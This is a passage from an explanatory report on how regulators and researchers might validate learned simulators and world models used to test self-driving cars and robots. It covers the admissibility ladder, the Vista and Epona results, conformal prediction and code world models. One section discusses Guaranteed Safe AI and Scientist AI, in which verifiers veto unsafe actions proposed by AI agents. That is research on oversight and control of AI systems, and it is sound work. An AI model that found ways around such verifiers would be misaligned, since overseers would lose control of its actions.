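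Similar requirements are spreading beyond Europe. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which calls for validated virtual testing, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must combine simulation with track tests and real-world trials. The text put to the vote included an amendment requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

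### Why a learned simulator does not fit

The EU's credibility rules cover "any simulation model or virtual toolchain", which would include a learned one. A March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, prepared for unlimited numbers of self-parking cars but left the credibility rules unchanged.

A learned simulator can meet some of these rules easily. Its developer can store each version and make a video generator's output repeatable by fixing its random seed. Verification is much harder, because the regulation defines it as a comparison with the simulator's conceptual and mathematical models, and a video generator has no such models separate from its network. Its parameters determine how a car brakes on a wet road, but nobody can look up the value it uses for grip. In a conventional simulator, engineers can also validate tyres, sensors and traffic separately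 before combining them, whereas one network may generate all of these at once.

Under the regulation, verification should provide assurance even about inputs that nobody can test. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that this requires a theory of how the device works. He imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. A tester who gets correct answers to 120 questions learns nothing about the other entries, because no rule connects them. Worden thinks testing large neural networks has the same limitation.

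If testers choose 120 questions at random from those that users will ask, and a model answers all of them correctly, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.5% of its answers to users will be wrong. This holds only while users keep asking the same kinds of question. A world model's accuracy on recorded driving doesn't carry over in the same way to tests of a driving policy, because the policy may choose actions that are rare in the training log.

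Oefinger and colleagues describe testing with a learned simulator as an inversion of trust, because an ordinary test uses a trusted simulator to evaluate an untrusted policy, whereas a learned simulator needs testing itself. Paired trials can measure its sim-to-real gap in the scenes that researchers recreate, but it is hard to know how far those measurements apply to other scenes and policies. The paper calls the gap "immeasurable" because the simulator generates futures for which no recording exists, which overstates the problem.

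### The admissibility ladder

In July 2026, Oefinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich proposed the *admissibility ladder*, a way to organise the missing evidence. It has five levels, and a simulator has to satisfy each level before reaching the next.

| Level | What the developer may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The generated world looks plausible | Measures of visual quality and consistency over time |
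| L1 | The world responds to the policy's actions | Different commands produce correspondingly different results |
| L2 | Results are valid within declared limits | A description of the conditions covered in training, a maximum rollout length, and a detector that refuses inputs outside these limits |
| L3 | Developers can trace failures to the policy or the simulator | Known signs of failure outside the limits, and a method of attributing failures |
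| L4 | Within the limits, success in simulation predicts success in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real results |

In an L0 simulation of a car approaching a row of parked vans, the street looks convincing, but the car might slow down regardless of the policy's commands. At L1, the car slows when the policy brakes, but it might stop in half the distance a real car would need. L2 is the first level that requires a realistic stopping distance. The simulator must also abstain from evaluating the policy on a snowy street if its training data contained no snow.

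Suppose the developer runs the snowy scene anyway and the car hits a pedestrian. At L3, that result doesn't count as evidence about the policy's safety, but the developer can find out whether the policy braked too late or the simulator made the pedestrian appear from nowhere. A successful simulated drive can support a claim that the real car is safe only at L4, and even then the simulated accident rate could be wrong.

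Paired trials with robot arms have already produced the kind of correlation that L4 requires. But because the levels must be passed in order, a simulator with that correlation would still fail at L2 if it had no detector for unfamiliar inputs. This seems too strict for a developer who only wants to choose the best of several policies in familiar scenes. It is more reasonable for a safety certificate, because without a detector the simulator would give results for scenes unlike any in the trials without flagging them.

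### Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two openly available driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Both generate video of the road ahead for a commanded path. The researchers used 400 recorded clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as turning or stopping. A separate network estimated from each generated video which manoeuvre the car had made and what path it had taken. On real video, its path estimates were off by 0.77 metres on average.

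For L0, the researchers used the Fréchet video distance, which extracts features from real and generated clips with a neural network and measures how far apart the two sets of features are. They also used a version more sensitive to faults in motion, and a similar measure of how realistic the car's paths were as a group.

| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet video distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
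| Version more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Distance between real and generated paths as a group (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Carried out the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Finished within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest rollout with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

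Epona followed commands better than Vista, although Vista produced better video. Both passed L1 by matching the commanded manoeuvre more often than the one time in eight expected of a model that ignored its commands. Even Epona finished more than 3 metres from the commanded endpoint in 72% of clips. It was almost perfect on curves and at constant speed, but both models handled starting and stopping poorly, which is a serious weakness in a simulator meant to test whether a car stops for pedestrians.

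The last row gives the researchers' estimate of how long each model can be trusted to follow a path. They chose a threshold of 1.8 metres because it is half the width of a typical American lane. At 50 km/h, a car takes about two seconds to stop on a dry road, so Vista's limit of 1.6 seconds wouldn't cover a full emergency stop. Both limits may also be too long, because the error is averaged over the whole path, including the start, when the car has barely drifted. If the error grows steadily from zero, a car with an average error of 1.7 metres will be about 3.4 metres off by the end, though some of that may be along the road instead of across it.

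The two rankings are clearly reversed, but the comparison covers only one pair of models. Their Fréchet video distances differ by only about 5%, so the evidence that Vista looks better comes mainly from the motion-sensitive version of that metric. The researchers also scored Vista on previously published videos but generated Epona's themselves with an adapter, so the conditions weren't identical. As they point out, one such case proves only that visual quality and how well a model follows commands can diverge, not how often they do.

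The test compared each generated path with the command, not with how a real car moves when given that command, so neither model has fully met L2. Neither model has a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Oefinger and colleagues leave open whether their five levels are sufficient and in the right order. They add that L3 needs records of real failures, which are scarce and specific to each field.

### Recognising inputs outside the training range

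The whole ladder depends on the detector at L2. One way to build it is to measure how far a new scene is from the training scenes in the model's own compressed representations. Another is to check whether the models in an ensemble disagree, though this misses any error they all share. The detector has to consider the scene and the action together, because an unusual swerve on an ordinary street may be as unfamiliar as a street in the snow.

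Some changes are invisible to a detector. If the shop manager waxes the floor, the delivery robot's camera may show the same aisle as before, and the simulator will keep predicting the grip of the unwaxed floor.

False alarms also accumulate during a rollout. If a detector wrongly rejects 1% of familiar steps, and these errors are independent, it will interrupt about 63% of familiar 100-step rollouts. A developer can make the detector less sensitive, but it will miss more unfamiliar steps. Oefinger and colleagues report that no protocol yet exists for declaring a model's training range and reliably detecting departures from it across different kinds of robot.

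A detector that works well also limits what simulation can contribute to adaptability. Developers most want to simulate conditions they can't easily record, such as a new city or a rare emergency, and the detector should reject these most often. A rejection is still useful because it shows where developers need real data.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns past errors into a margin for the next prediction. It works with any model, however opaque. Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts where a customer will be in half a second. The developer sets aside 99 recorded encounters that played no part in training, one from each of 99 trips, and measures the model's error in each. In general, with n such encounters and an accepted failure rate of α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

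k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a failure rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 40 cm, the robot draws a circle with a radius of 40 cm around each predicted position, and the next customer will be inside the circle with a probability of at least 90%.

If the new encounter is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are sorted by size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how its errors are distributed.

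The guarantee is an average over all encounters, so predictions can still be dangerously unreliable for one group. If adults make up 90% of customers and are inside the circle 94% of the time, the average is 90% even if children, the other 10%, are inside it only 54% of the time. Guaranteeing a very low failure rate also takes a lot of data. For a rate of one in 10,000, the developer needs at least 9,999 recorded encounters, and with exactly that number the margin is the largest error among them.

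The same ranking can set the threshold for a detector of unfamiliar scenes. The developer scores every recorded scene by how unusual it looks, then rejects a new scene if its score would rank among the highest 1%. This limits false alarms on familiar scenes to 1%, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of the unfamiliar ones. For example, a robot may still slip on a waxed floor if the wax doesn't raise the scene's score, even though the limit on false alarms holds.

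All of this assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping the new case with any of the old ones would leave the probabilities unchanged. Customers can break this assumption by getting used to the robot. Once they learn that it always stops, they may step in front of it more readily and become harder to predict. If the errors follow a bell curve and their typical size grows by half, the circle that contained 90% of customers will contain only about 73%. A new policy can also break the assumption, because customers may react differently to a robot that drives differently.

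In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version of conformal prediction that widens the error margin whenever the real outcome falls outside it and narrows the margin whenever the outcome falls inside. Over a long period, this brings the average failure rate back to the chosen level even if behaviour changes. However, the method responds to a change only after predictions start to miss. It also requires observing what really happened after each prediction, which is possible for a robot on the shop floor but not for a simulator used before deployment.

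### World models written as code

A developer can make the model itself readable instead of testing an opaque one from outside. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) do this with a tool called OpenWorld in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. A person describes the state, the possible actions and the rules in plain language, and a language model writes a program that calculates the next state. For the shop's stockroom, the state might list the number of cartons on each shelf, and one rule might be that moving a carton leaves the total unchanged.

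OpenWorld accepts the program only if it has the required form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking any declared *invariant*, a condition that must always hold. Here, one invariant could be that no shelf contains a negative number of cartons. A second language model can also check the program against the rules.

Schwoebel and colleagues tested this on three small simulated worlds: a software project, a shared orchard and a queue of patients. The accepted programs predicted all 24 rollouts of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted one step at a time made errors in all 24, and those errors compounded. The programs also correctly answered every question about values ten times outside the usual range, while a small neural network trained on 10,000 transitions got none of these right.

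These results don't show that code is generally the better way to learn about an unfamiliar world. The person had already supplied the rules, whereas the neural network had to work them out from examples. The correct answers also came from short programs with no randomness, which suits a method that writes short programs. The tests come from OpenWorld's own developers, who describe the comparison as a matter of scope, not a contest.

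The most informative result came from a weaker language model. The checks accepted every program it wrote, but none followed the rules exactly. Similarly, a stockroom program could lose track of returned goods and still pass because it kept every number above zero. Schwoebel and colleagues say that "verified" here means consistent with the declared conditions and test cases, not that the program matches the real domain.

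Code worlds may also help with adaptability. The researchers trained a language model on examples from 128 small worlds, each with its own hidden rule for transforming lists of numbers. It then solved 40% of problems from 60 worlds it had never seen, compared with 6% for a version trained on deliberately corrupted answers. Practice in many accurate worlds therefore carried over to new ones. However, the new worlds were puzzles of the same family, a much smaller change than a new shop.

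Schwoebel and colleagues accept that writing the model as code shifts the mismatch with reality without removing it. The remaining errors come from the rules people supply and from converting camera images into the program's variables. In a shop, for example, stock levels and opening hours are easy to encode, but nobody knows the rule that determines when a shopper at the yoghurt shelf will step backwards.

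### Proving safety relative to a world model

With an explicit model, a developer can go beyond testing and try to prove that an agent will behave acceptably in every situation the model allows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as a general approach to AI safety. The approach needs a world model that describes the effects of the agent's actions, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the agent meets the specification in that model.

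The obvious objection is that such a proof can reach a false conclusion if the world model is wrong. Suppose the specification allows the delivery robot at most a 10% chance of hitting anybody in 1,000 trips. If the risk in the world model is one in 10,000 per trip, the chance over 1,000 trips is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%, and the verifier can prove that the robot meets the specification. If the real risk is one in 500, the chance is about 86%, so the robot fails the specification even though every step of the proof follows from the model.

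Proponents reply that a world model can include every possibility that the evidence hasn't ruled out, rather than a single figure, so that the proof covers the worst of them. Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has a related proposal called Scientist AI. As Worden describes it, this system would take no actions itself but would weigh several theories of the world by their probability and use them to estimate the risk of actions that other AI systems propose. If its theories gave estimates of the robot's risk ranging from one in 10,000 to one in 400, a cautious verifier would reject the robot until further trials narrowed the range.

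This approach handles uncertainty about a known risk well. It is weaker against a risk that none of the theories includes, and allowing for more possibilities makes it harder to prove that any useful action is safe.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes to keep checking the model while the agent is at work. In its example, a warehouse robot that trained mainly in the main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe. The model wasn't trained on the forklifts that use the shortcut, so the verifier should mark that route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. A related method keeps every model that is consistent with the data so far, and changes the robot's policy only if the change is an improvement in all of them.

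Worden adds that a model used to veto harmful actions has to cover people as well as physics, since much of the harm an AI system can do is social. He would build it from conventional software so that engineers can understand it. But this would mean writing rules for human behaviour, which even models fitted to large amounts of human data often fail to predict.

The approach is still mainly a research programme. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a project on it, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 under Dalrymple. According to Delgrange, methods that verify an agent while it learns either need an accurate model of the dangers, need complete knowledge of the dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. Checking a change against every plausible model works mostly in small settings with fixed data. Oefinger and colleagues cite one project that proves properties of camera-based controllers,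 but it does so within a learned model that allows only one outcome for each action, whereas an action in a crowded shop can have many.

### What governments could require

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald et al., 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reviews the tests that a government might use for world models. It concludes that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Older video benchmarks measure visual quality and smoothness but not whether objects obey physical laws. Newer benchmarks test physical understanding, but a model can score well and still reason poorly about physics or fail when conditions change.

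This judgment comes from a review of existing tests rather than an experiment, but the case of Vista and Epona supports it. It still leaves regulators with a method. Accreditation is always for a particular use, so even an excellent general benchmark couldn't replace trials of a particular car on the kinds of road where it will drive.

The brief gives special attention to developers who use the same model for training and testing. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world models that one learned model can now serve both purposes. If the model underestimates how easily a car skids in the rain, a policy trained in it will learn to drive too fast, and will then score well in testing because the test contains the same error.

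Zhang and colleagues ask governments to fund research on how to measure these models. In the United States, they want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop shared evaluation methods, and the agencies responsible for each sector to define the relevant operating conditions and the rules for reporting incidents. Until those methods are ready, they want existing safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field tests. They also say the strictness of the rules should depend on how a system is used, not on what type of model it contains.

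The brief also recommends evaluators who are independent of the developer and choose the test conditions themselves. A city that buys a self-driving shuttle may have to rely on the manufacturer's simulator, because only the manufacturer knows the details of its sensors and past failures. The city then can't tell a robust shuttle from one that does well only in scenes the manufacturer picked. The brief therefore recommends that public agencies be able to examine a supplier's simulator and that they combine it with real tests. It also calls for a time-stamped record of what each system perceived, inferred and did, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

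The brief also asks for public datasets of robot movements and the commands that caused them, since a few large companies hold most of this data. Such datasets would help outside evaluators, but they would also help companies that build world models. The institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, and Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs World Labs. The brief discloses both facts and states that no outside body influenced its conclusions.

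Zhang and colleagues expect even strong tests to miss some rare conditions, so they want monitoring to continue after deployment. The EU regulation already requires this for automated vehicles. Each year, the manufacturer must show that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the safety assessment made before they went on sale. If that assessment relied on simulation, the comparison also tests the simulator under conditions its developers didn't choose. But an error about rare accidents may take years of driving to show up, and by then the software and the behaviour of other road users may have changed.
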